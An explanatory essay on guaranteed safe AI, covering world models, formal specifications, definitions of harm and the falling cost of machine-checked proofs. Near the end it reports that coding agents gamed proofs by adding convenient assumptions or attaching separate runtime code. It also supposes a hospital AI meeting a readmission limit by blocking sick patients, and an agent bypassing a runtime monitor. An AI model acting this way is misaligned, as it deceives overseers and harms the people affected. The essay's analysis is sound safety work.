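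After 50 moves and about $15 of computing, the function was accurate enough for planning solutions to basic levels, including some with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed over a million moves. GPT-4 solved only about 15% of basic levels when it chose the moves itself, although its training data probably included text about Sokoban.

If several programs fit the recorded moves, WorldCoder selects one in which the agent can reach its goal. This helps the agent explore, but a safety engineer would want the opposite preference, because a sound over-approximation also has to include the possibility that the plan fails. WorldCoder also assumes a world without chance or hidden information.

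Atari games are harder, because objects move continuously, some of them unpredictably. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, each covering one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system multiplies their predictions together, giving more weight to programs that have predicted well and deleting those that have predicted badly.

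PoE-World built a model of the platform game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with more than 4,000 lines of code, from less than a minute of recorded play and up to 3,000 further steps. An agent that planned with this model reached the game's first key in five of nine attempts. A standard reinforcement learning method never reached the key in 20 million steps, though with that much training it played the simpler game Pong far better than PoE-World did.

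The model was still often wrong. On 1,000 random frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it predicted 76% of the moving objects' attributes correctly, but got the whole next frame right only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. WorldCoder's program, which had fewer than 100 lines, let the player fly and included bullets that don't exist in the game.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues say that their model tends to over-approximate what can happen, for example by predicting a general downward movement instead of the exact physics of a landing. But this isn't the sound over-approximation that a guarantee requires. The system adds noise so that the small programs don't rule out any movement, but nobody has proved that the resulting probabilities are upper or lower bounds. The system also learns hard constraints that exclude apparently impossible scenes. These constraints raised the number of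 successful plans from two to five out of nine, but if one is wrong, the model excludes something that can happen.

### Programs that pass every test

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried the method on ten board and card games. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of each game and recordings of five matches. They had invented four of the games, so Gemini couldn't have been trained on code for them. Software turned each recorded move into tests, and Gemini revised its program for each game until the program passed them all or Gemini ran out of attempts.

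Gemini produced correct models of the five games without hidden information, including backgammon and a new variant of chess. A conventional search program using these models played about as well as one using the real rules, and it beat Gemini when Gemini chose its own moves. The method matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games overall.

Games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, were harder to model. The researchers tested each program on 10,000 new moves.

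| Game | Tests passed on recorded moves | Tests passed on new moves |
|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% |
| Hand of war (new) | 100% | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | 78% | 75% |

Gemini failed to program gin rummy's complicated scoring correctly, even after 500 calls. The results for Bargaining and Hand of war are more worrying for safety, because those programs passed every available test and were still wrong almost 2% of the time. By the earlier calculation of how errors add up, a 1.9% chance of error per move reduces the guarantee for a 40-move plan to below 50%.

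The recordings behind these figures revealed the hidden information afterwards. When the researchers withheld that information, Gemini's program for Bargaining still passed all its training tests, but its reconstructions of the hidden events fitted only 67% of new observations, down from 100%. The programs still played about as well as before, so a model that wins games may be too inaccurate to support a guarantee.

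### Learning a world without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1% on it. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) told a coding agent to write a Python model of each game, check it against everything observed so far, simplify it, and plan with it before acting. The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and eight with the slightly older GPT-5.4.

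A separate program ran the agent's plans and stopped as soon as the game differed from the model's prediction, much like the runtime monitor in a GS AI design. But the agent could also send moves directly to the game, which a gatekeeper would have to prevent.

The results varied a lot. In one game, GPT-5.5 used 1,586 moves without completing the first level, while GPT-5.4 completed four of the six levels. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong model too early and keeps refining it. He suggests maintaining several competing models. This would also suit guaranteed safe AI, since a verifier can require a plan to be safe in all of them. That requirement helps only if at least one model allows for what really happens. Rodionov notes that the games are much simpler than the real world, because they proceed in discrete steps and involve no chance.

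When people supply the rules, code has a clear advantage over learned models. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model turns a declared set of rules into a simulator, which software verifies before use. The simulator's predictions stay exact however many steps it runs, whereas small errors in learned models build up. But the predictions are exact only relative to the declared rules, so if a rule about the real world is wrong, the simulator will repeat the mistake at every step.

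### Simulators that learn from data

A neural simulator predicts the next images from recent images and an action. It can learn from any environment with enough recordings, without anyone writing down the objects or rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, explains that learned models can be very faithful but are hard to verify, whereas programs are verifiable and reusable, but each environment needs its own.

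Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that Diamond, a learned simulator, still sometimes predicted that a player would walk through a wall after training on almost 100 hours of recordings. An engineer could look for the rule about walls in a program and correct it, but Diamond has no line of code that states the rule. A trained black-box simulator therefore reaches only level 1 on the GS AI scale for world models. A program written by a language model can reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

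Code and learned simulators can also work together. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains a program that controls what happens in a virtual world, and a neural video model draws the result. A proof could cover the program but not the video model.

A safety system needs the reverse step, from camera images to symbols, and the code experiments mostly avoid it. WorldCoder is given a list of objects, and PoE-World relies on an object detector that the researchers had to repair by hand for each game. A real car or robot would still face this grounding problem.

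### A robot that plays table tennis

Games have exact rules, so a program that models a game correctly always exists. Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to think good enough models of the real world exist too. The loss-of-control scenarios that worry them most involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. Such an AI must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a sound model has to cover every plan the AI might propose. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form nobody can read.

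Ammann's practical example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers added three springs to the model instead of simulating the rubber in detail. Ammann says this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, and she concludes that a model can often ignore the small-scale physics.

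Ammann acknowledges that nobody had certified a limit on the error of the springs. To make the model sound, engineers would have to replace each predicted bounce with a range that contains every possible real one. If the ball's direction could be wrong by 2 degrees either way, its position could be wrong by almost 10 centimetres either way at the far end of the table, 2.74 metres away, and the range would grow again with each return. Measurements alone can't show that 2 degrees is enough, because a worn bat or a humid day might produce a larger error.

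Ammann suggests adding a runtime monitor and a backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring, but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model is right, so the monitor is still needed to check the model. His point does count against calling the whole system guaranteed, because a monitor may detect an error too late. By then a table tennis robot would have lost a point, but a surgical robot could have injured someone.

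### Proving a DNA synthesiser safe

The longest argument about world models concerns machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues want an AI to verify that each order is low-risk. Andrew Dickson objected that this would require simulating a whole human body.

Ammann's answer is that the verifier doesn't need a precise prediction. It needs a condition C that every harmful order meets:

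if an order is harmful, then C holds

The machine can make the order if C doesn't hold, because the order is then harmless, but it refuses if C holds, because the order might be harmful. This is a valid way to avoid the full simulation, and it uses the same logic as the temperature limit.

However, the first step has to be true without exception. Dickson points out that an order can cause harm in more than one way. If C covers only one of them, the model isn't an over-approximation, and some dangerous orders will be proved safe. Defenders therefore need to show that their list of ways is complete, and faster computers alone can't do that.

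A complete condition could still rule out too many harmless orders. Suppose a laboratory places 1,000 orders, one of them harmful, and the check refuses that one and 400 others. The check is sound, but the laboratory will look for another supplier. Ammann would reduce the number of useful orders refused by allowing those for which a countermeasure already exists. That would make the system more practical, but the system would guarantee only that people can respond to a harm, not that the order is harmless.

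According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the narrower goal mentioned earlier, a machine that can't make certain known pathogens, doesn't need a complex model. It requires a reliable way to recognise pathogens on a list, and it gives no protection against dangers that aren't listed.

### The human psychology objection

A commenter challenged Ammann to provide either a sound over-approximation of human psychology or a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting that psychology.

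A nondeterministic model can avoid predicting what people will do by allowing every physically possible reaction, but a verifier using it would reject too much to be useful. Suppose an AI sends advice to the operator of a dam. In such a model, the operator might respond to any message by opening all the gates and flooding the valley, so the verifier has to reject every message, even a harmless greeting. The verifier can approve a message only if the model rules out some reactions, and nobody knows how to prove that a clever message can't produce them.

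Engineers can avoid the problem by making the dam safe whatever the operator does, for example by mechanically limiting how far the gates open. They can also restrict the AI to a fixed script or to answers that allow no choice of wording. These sensible precautions limit the AI's influence over people without modelling psychology. Ammann gives no figure for the share of valuable work that would still be possible under such limits.

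Large groups are easier to predict than individuals, but only while people decide independently. If each of a million homes has a 10% chance of using the oven at six o'clock, the number of ovens in use will almost always be within 1,000 of 100,000. If an AI sends all of those homes the same message about cheap electricity, their decisions are no longer independent, and the total could be very different. A model of demand therefore has to include the messages the AI can send to customers.

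### Where both sides expect models to work

Both sides accept that formal models work for software, and Hatfield-Dodds grants that they suit other closed, well-understood domains. Dickson expects safer cars and drones, which would come from checking their approximate models of the road or the air. Neither side expects useful models of open conversation or of particular people's choices.

Ammann and Dickson disagree about systems in between, such as power grids, supply chains and laboratory processes. Ammann thinks the science is often good enough to prove useful limits on what these systems will do, while Dickson expects only estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues would combine strict models of a system's machinery with looser models of the people around it. The overall guarantee would then depend heavily on how loose the models of people had to be.

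Ammann acknowledges in a plan for ARIA that verification may have to check whether models of climate, epidemics and the economy are consistent instead of whether they are correct. Checking consistency could expose contradictions between different experts' assumptions. But a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about how fast the disease spreads.

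## Can what we care about be written as a specification?

Besides a world model, a verifier needs a safety specification. How hard the specification is to write depends on what it has to protect. Engineers routinely specify that a drone must stay inside a safe region. Specifying that a program does what its user wanted takes more effort and often goes wrong. Nobody has yet written a good formal specification of advice that does no harm.

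### Rules for controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing safety specifications as routine in the design of automatic controllers, and give robots, drones and medical devices as examples. Engineers often use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A rule for the insulin pump might be:

□ (glucose < 4 → ◇≤5 dose_rate = 0)

The sign □ means "at every moment", → means "if … then", and ◇≤5 means "at some moment in the next five minutes". In words, the rule is "At every moment, if blood sugar is below 4, then at some moment in the next five minutes the pump delivers no insulin."

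The formula is short, and every symbol in it refers to something a device can measure, but it's easy to misread. A pump that pauses for one second and then carries on satisfies it, though a doctor might think it requires the pump to stop and stay off. To keep the pump off for half an hour, the engineer has to write ◇≤5 □≤30 dose_rate = 0.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which studied how people misunderstand a standard form of temporal logic, warns that verification tools will apply a property as written even if its author has misunderstood it. *STL* (2023) tested whether people, including some with no training in formal methods, could use temporal-logic specifications to judge a system's behaviour. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy for people to interpret, and that experts overestimate how readable they are. This is a problem for guaranteed safe AI, which relies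 on people to approve the specification. Engineers can at least check a rule as short as the pump's for surprising behaviour that it permits, such as the one-second pause.

### Programs that do what their users want

Ordinary software can be hard to specify because the user's request is ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that appeared twice. A formal specification determines which list the program must produce, but somebody has to choose the right specification, and only the user knows which one that is.

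A specification that is too strict rejects correct programs, so the proof fails and someone investigates. One that is too weak accepts wrong programs, and nothing alerts anyone. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate this with sorting. Suppose the specification is:

for all positions i < j: output[i] ≤ output[j]

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A proof that this program meets the specification would be valid, even though the program is useless. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

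Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it required only that everything in the result appear in both lists, so an empty result always passed. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that one tool found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, and that each bug let an incorrect program pass verification.

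*DafnyCert* defines a specification as weak if two programs that satisfy it can give different outputs for the same valid input. Anyone can confirm the weakness by running both programs. This test would catch the sorting mistake, but a specification can pass it and still be wrong. For example, a specification that requires decreasing order when the user wanted increasing order would pass, because it allows only one output for each list.

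### How well AI writes specifications

In recent measurements, AI-written specifications matched the request between about 25% and 97% of the time. Much of this spread comes from differences in the tasks and the scoring.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports the highest figure, 97.4%, for a system called LeetProof. But in the same evaluation, only 89.9% of the specifications counted as correct or defensible, and 150 of 188 as logically equivalent to the human-written ones.

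*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems from programming contests. The researchers turned each specification into a program and ran it on test cases, including ones contestants had designed to break each other's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8% of 581 tasks, and the other frontier models passed on 51% to 58%. When a language model judged the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures the tests had found.

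A low score can also reflect weak proving. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best model scored 28%. A specification passed only if language models could find a machine-checked proof for every example of correct behaviour. The best of them managed this for only 30% of the specifications that human experts had written, so the 28% score is weak evidence about the quality of the AI's specifications.

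The most worrying result comes from *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three models a written requirement and a program that didn't meet it, without mentioning the fault. A good specification should make verification of such a program fail. Each model's specifications matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. Many of the other attempts contained syntax errors or were too complex to classify. The researchers had also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered the scores.

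Between 4% and 9% of the faulty programs passed verification, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the specification described what the faulty code did instead of what the user had asked for. With GPT-5.5, this caused 27 of the 33 false approvals, and the other six came from specifications that were too weak. An AI that writes the program and the specification could make the same mistake in both, and the proof would then confirm that they agree.

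Amster and colleagues try to prevent this kind of bias by having one model translate the specification into English without seeing the original request, and another compare the translation with the request. In one case, the user wanted to remove the first element of a list, but the translation described a list without its last element, which exposed the error. For specifications in the language Dafny, this method raised the average of two scores, the share of good specifications accepted and the share of bad ones caught, from 88.9% to 93.1%. Most of the gain across the four languages they tested came from fewer false alarms. A safety check needs to catch bad specifications, but in Lean the share caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%.

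### A formal definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice as their example of something much harder to specify than the correct output of a sorting program. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on countless facts about that person and the world. Engineers could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

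Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a formal definition. Halpern is also a co-author of the GS AI paper, whose appendix proposes a definition along the same lines. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 for the person concerned, and an event harms that person if two conditions hold:

- The actual outcome has a lower utility than a chosen default.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

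In their main example, an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, but the cars would collide in eight. The autonomous car steers into the safety fence and Bob is mildly injured. Being unhurt has a utility of 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the other car 0. The default is that Bob is unhurt.

The first condition holds because 0.5 is less than 1. The second also holds, even though Bob would have been worse off if the car had done nothing, because the definition allows us to keep other facts as they were. One of those facts is that the car did not hit the stationary car. If we keep that fact and remove the crash into the fence, Bob is unhurt. So by this definition, steering into the fence harmed him.

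Beckers and colleagues need this step for cases like that of a man who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack harmed him, even though he would have died anyway. To separate such cases from Bob's, they add strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. Doing nothing would have led to a worse outcome for Bob, with a utility of 0, so the car did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that it made the right choice.

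Bob disagrees. He says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. Whether the car harmed him therefore depends on which options someone put in the model.

Whether an action counts as harm also depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues suggest that leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are expected income, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The causes and the waiter's utilities are the same in both places, and only the default differs. They consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows exactly what people disagree about. That is useful in a court or a debate, but a verifier needs one answer, so someone has to choose a default for every person the AI might affect.

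*Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, defines harm by comparison with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that if a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a severe allergic reaction, the doctor took the default action, so under this definition the doctor did no harm. The paper objects in turn that Beckers and colleagues leave too much freedom in choosing which facts to keep fixed.

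Such a definition would also be difficult to apply to a large world model. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but they expect the relevant models to be small. A model of everyone affected by a chatbot's advice would be large. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version "just a starting point".

### Goodhart's law

When harm is too hard to define, engineers can use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. Goodhart's law is a warning against this: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

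Suppose a hospital uses an AI to plan when patients go home, and requires that fewer than 10% of them return within 30 days. Normally, a high return rate suggests that doctors are discharging people too early. But the AI could also meet the limit by making it hard for sick patients to come back.

The danger grows with the AI's ability to search. Suppose that, of all the plans that meet the limit, one in 10,000 harms patients. If a manager picks one of these plans at random, the risk is 0.01%. If an AI compares a million of them and picks the cheapest, about 100 of the plans it compares will be harmful. If neglecting patients saves money, the plan it picks will probably be harmful too. A specification that worked well for human planners can therefore fail with a stronger optimiser, even if the hospital hasn't changed.

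Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification for a capable AI may have to be highly accurate for this reason. They also require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. An AI with a return rate of 9% then has no reason to aim for zero. This helps, but the AI in the example is minimising cost, so it still benefits from any harmful plan that the limit permits.

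Learning the specification from examples of what people prefer doesn't solve the problem either. Most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, fit several sets of preferences, and the learned specification is usually unreadable.

### Is a complete specification impossible?

Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles are fundamental. The paper, a short summary of ongoing work, makes two theoretical claims.

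For an AI, checking whether it has interpreted its instructions consistently is NP-complete, even in a simplified setting. This means no known method can do it quickly in every case. But the result is about the hardest cases, and practical instructions may be much easier. A computer can also check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, so an AI could spend a long time looking for a consistent interpretation and then give it to a small checker, much as it would with a proof.

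The other claim is that no specification can fully capture an ambiguous outside concept such as harm. In Young's notation,

I(O; I) < H(O)

H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about whether something is harmful. I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young proposes dividing I(O; I) by H(O) to score how well an AI is aligned.

Besides uncertainty, the inequality relies on Young's assumption that harm is external to the specification and depends on context. Without that assumption, a specification could always give the right answer, which would remove all the uncertainty and make the two sides equal. The assumption is reasonable, but the mathematical result is then mostly a restatement of it.

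The proposed score can also favour the more dangerous specification. Suppose half of all possible actions are harmful, so that H(O) is 1 bit. One specification correctly classifies 90% of both harmful and harmless actions, and scores 0.53. Another forbids every harmful action and half of the harmless ones, and scores 0.31. The second specification is less informative, but it permits no harmful actions, while the first permits one in ten.

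Young's remedy is to put physical limits on a machine, for example on its speed, force and reach, that hold whatever its software decides. A circuit breaker works this way because it responds only to the current. Such limits are themselves simple specifications, and they suit a robot arm much better than a chatbot.

### What defenders reply

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI don't need a complete definition of harm if they can forbid a larger set of states that is easier to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or until a certain date. These rules are precise and useful, but they cover only the cases they name, like a ban on listed pathogens.

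Another proposal is to specify the whole system instead of each part. Nobody can formally define what a correct pedestrian detector does, but engineers can require that the car never touch a person and treat the detector's output as uncertain. The rule then contains no learned symbol such as `pedestrian`. This works for cars because a collision is a physical event, but bad advice often has no comparable event to specify.

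AI can help find gaps in a specification, for example by producing cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. Lahiri's TiCoder does something similar for programs by finding inputs on which several possible programs give different outputs and asking the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly evaluated from 40% to 84%. The same method could expose gaps in a definition of harm, but people often disagree about what counts as harmful, while users can easily say what they want from a list.

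Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of the AI's goals. A company that trains a chatbot with rewards also has a gap between what it measures and what it wants. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the gap is unique to formal methods, but it is less effective against companies that write their principles in ordinary language.

### Principles in plain language

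Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version has 84 pages and is addressed mainly to Claude, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It gives the reasons for Anthropic's principles so that the model can apply them in situations no rule covers. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced professionals to use their judgement instead of a checklist. The company keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour, because fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test.

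OpenAI's Model Spec is more like a rulebook. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), Xie, Pawagi and colleagues divided the Spec into 405 rules, each with a level of authority. Higher levels override lower ones, so the researchers looked for conflicts between rules at the same level. They left the rules in English because translating them into logic tends to lose defaults, exceptions and the differences between "may", "should" and "must". Amazon faces a related difficulty when it translates company policies into logic.

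A language model reported 13 possible conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. One rule is not to change parts of a text unless the user asks. Another is that code should normally run without syntax errors. If a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in return, no answer satisfies both rules. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions.

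If a formal specification contained such a contradiction, no system could satisfy it in that situation. A language model can choose a sensible compromise, perhaps by fixing the error and marking the change in a comment. This flexibility lets plain-language principles cover far more than formulas can, including questions about stopping a medicine or ending a marriage, for which nobody has a formal specification.

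However, nobody can prove that a model follows a natural-language specification. Most people will find Anthropic's document easier to read than temporal logic, but what it means in practice depends on how the network interprets it. The GS AI scale therefore puts natural-language specifications that a black-box AI interprets at level 2 of 7, just below hand-written formal rules for limited properties. Outsiders can test the model's behaviour, within the usual limits of testing, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may depart from the Model Spec. Checking the text for conflicts is also less conclusive than checking a formula, since Xie and colleagues can't know how many conflicts their method missed.

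A company can use both methods in one product. If a medical chatbot also controls an insulin pump, written principles can guide what it tells the patient, while the 10-unit limit applies to every command it sends to the pump.

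## Are proofs cheap enough, and what do they cover?

For decades, proving a program correct took far more work than writing it. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long. The project took about 25 person-years, of which roughly 20 went into the proof and its tools and about two into writing the kernel.

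The 2009 proof shows that the C code does only what a shorter, more abstract description of the kernel allows. Students using the kernel and programmers starting to move it to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the code, and verification found another 144. But the proof assumes that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code work correctly.

Later proofs removed some of these assumptions. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, reports that the team extended the result to the compiled code on one type of processor. They also proved that a program can't change or read another program's data without permission, if the system is set up suitably. This second proof doesn't cover timing, so one program might still learn something from how long another takes.

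There is good evidence that such proofs remove bugs. The seL4 project cites researchers who used six years of processor time to look for cases where CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof, produced wrong code. They found none, but found some in every other compiler they tested. The seL4 developers still test their kernel, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

### The helicopter that hackers couldn't take over

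DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested verified software on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS. In 2013 its team of professional hackers broke into Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4, dividing it into partitions and allowing only a few kinds of message between them.

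DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that the hackers had six weeks to attack the new version and failed. DARPA then gave them control of the partition that ran the camera, and they couldn't break out of it. They failed again when they repeated the attack in flight, with test pilots on board.

The proofs covered less than DARPA's description suggests. DARPA says the engineers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code on a smaller test vehicle, a quadcopter, "with formal methods". Much of the helicopter's new code was in a language that rules out certain kinds of software crash but doesn't guarantee that a program does its job. The camera partition ran ordinary Linux, which the seL4 team expected to have security holes. The team had proved that the kernel keeps partitions apart, but their argument from there to the security of the whole aircraft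 was informal.

The method was affordable because Boeing's own engineers did most of the work and only a small part of the code needed a full proof. The approach suits AI because an untrusted neural network could take the place of the untrusted camera. But the hackers could still have sent false pictures from the camera to the rest of the helicopter, and the kernel would have delivered them correctly.

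### What AI has done to the price

Mathematical proofs now take much less time and effort to write. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2). People had expected the job to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents completed it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean with occasional instructions from one researcher.

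Two months later, 1,000 agents running a newer model did it again in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that their proof was one-seventh as long. The agents had some help, since they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first attempt.

Axiom Math set out to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff and dozens of agents finished the work in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments and many small slips.

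Software has become cheaper to verify too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel written for teaching, in 102 days. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting cloud computers added to that. These costs exclude the labor of the people who wrote the 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day. Most prompts were short instructions to finish a particular proof, but in the longer ones people decided which abstractions the agents should use. The comparison with seL4 is also rough, because the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods.

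*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that verifying cryptographic code costs a few dollars per line. If a person-year costs $200,000, the proof of seL4 cost more than $500 per verified line. A kernel is harder to verify than most cryptographic code, but that can't account for a hundredfold difference.

### How often the agents succeed

Success rates depend heavily on the size of the task. In DafnyBench, an older test, a model must restore the verifier hints removed from 782 short programs. The rise from 68% to 96% that Max Tegmark reported comes from this test. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that 96% is the share of programs solved by at least one of several models. The best single model solved about 89%.

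Whole programs are harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects based on real software, each with a formal specification. The agents had 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met every requirement. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the requirements but completed only 27 projects. The requirements it didn't prove were mostly about a program as a whole, for example that its output accounts for every relevant input. To prove those, an agent has to find a fact that stays true throughout the program and build many smaller proofs on it.

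*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) presents a later, more successful prover that decides at each step which unproved goal is worth paying to work on. It had the highest success rate on all five benchmarks in the comparison, including Vero, and reached 100% on two of them.

Some agents also cheated. Of the requirements that the GPT-5.5 agent failed to prove, Ye and colleagues rejected 14% because its solution broke the rules. They had to guard against two tricks in particular. An agent can add a convenient assumption and prove everything from it, or use a Lean feature that attaches separate code to a function, so that the proof is about one version and the computer runs another. A proof checker accepts both, so somebody has to check which assumptions a proof uses and whether it is about the code that runs.

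### Theorems have agreed statements

Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem long before anyone could prove it. Anthropic could therefore use a program to confirm that its agents had proved the same statement already in Lean's main mathematical library, and nobody had to read the 13 million lines. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it relied on no assumptions about anything outside mathematics.

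Ordinary software has no such statement to compare with. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues wrote a formal specification for each of 500 real bug reports from a widely used benchmark. In one report, a user complains that a plotting program cuts off part of a histogram. The specification requires a box that contains every point of the plot and touches a point on each side. Without the second requirement, the program could satisfy the specification by drawing an enormous box.

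One study found that about a quarter of the repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed all the hidden tests were still wrong for some input. When the model was given a correct formal specification, the share of bugs it fixed rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with no specification, and only 56% of the ones it wrote passed an audit. So proofs catch errors that tests miss, but only after someone has supplied a correct specification, and AI does not yet write those reliably.

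Even these proofs don't directly cover the software that people use, because the programs are in Python and the proofs are about versions in languages that a verifier can handle. Ma and colleagues wrote down assumptions about the behavior of the existing functions that a repair calls, and looked for inputs that violated those assumptions. They also compared the verified version with the Python version on at least 100,000 inputs. Both steps are tests, so the final guarantee depends on testing as well as proof.

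*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a chip that one person designed with a fleet of AI agents. It makes the same distinction, concluding that AI has changed the cost of producing proofs but "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them". The project also supports a more hopeful claim, that people can use AI-written work at this speed only because a machine checks it.

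### Proofs about the network itself

All of these proofs concern ordinary code. Proving something about a neural network is a different problem, because the network has no written logic to follow. Most verifiers work on networks built from ReLUs, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. A tiny example with two of them is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

Suppose we want to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1. The quick method finds a range for each part. The first part lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, which only shows that f(x) lies between −1 and 2. That range is too loose to prove the claim. The exact method splits the problem at x = 1, where a ReLU switches on. When x is at most 1, the second part is 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1. When x is above 1, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1, so the claim holds in both cases.

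Each ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. That allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but their program could rule out most of them in large groups. Later tools combine quickly computed ranges with splitting into cases, and can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights.

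Those tools usually prove only modest properties of large classifiers. A typical result is that the label for a particular photo stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't cover other photos, including one of the same scene in snow. Leading language models are far larger than these classifiers, and nobody has a formal statement of good behaviour to prove about them.

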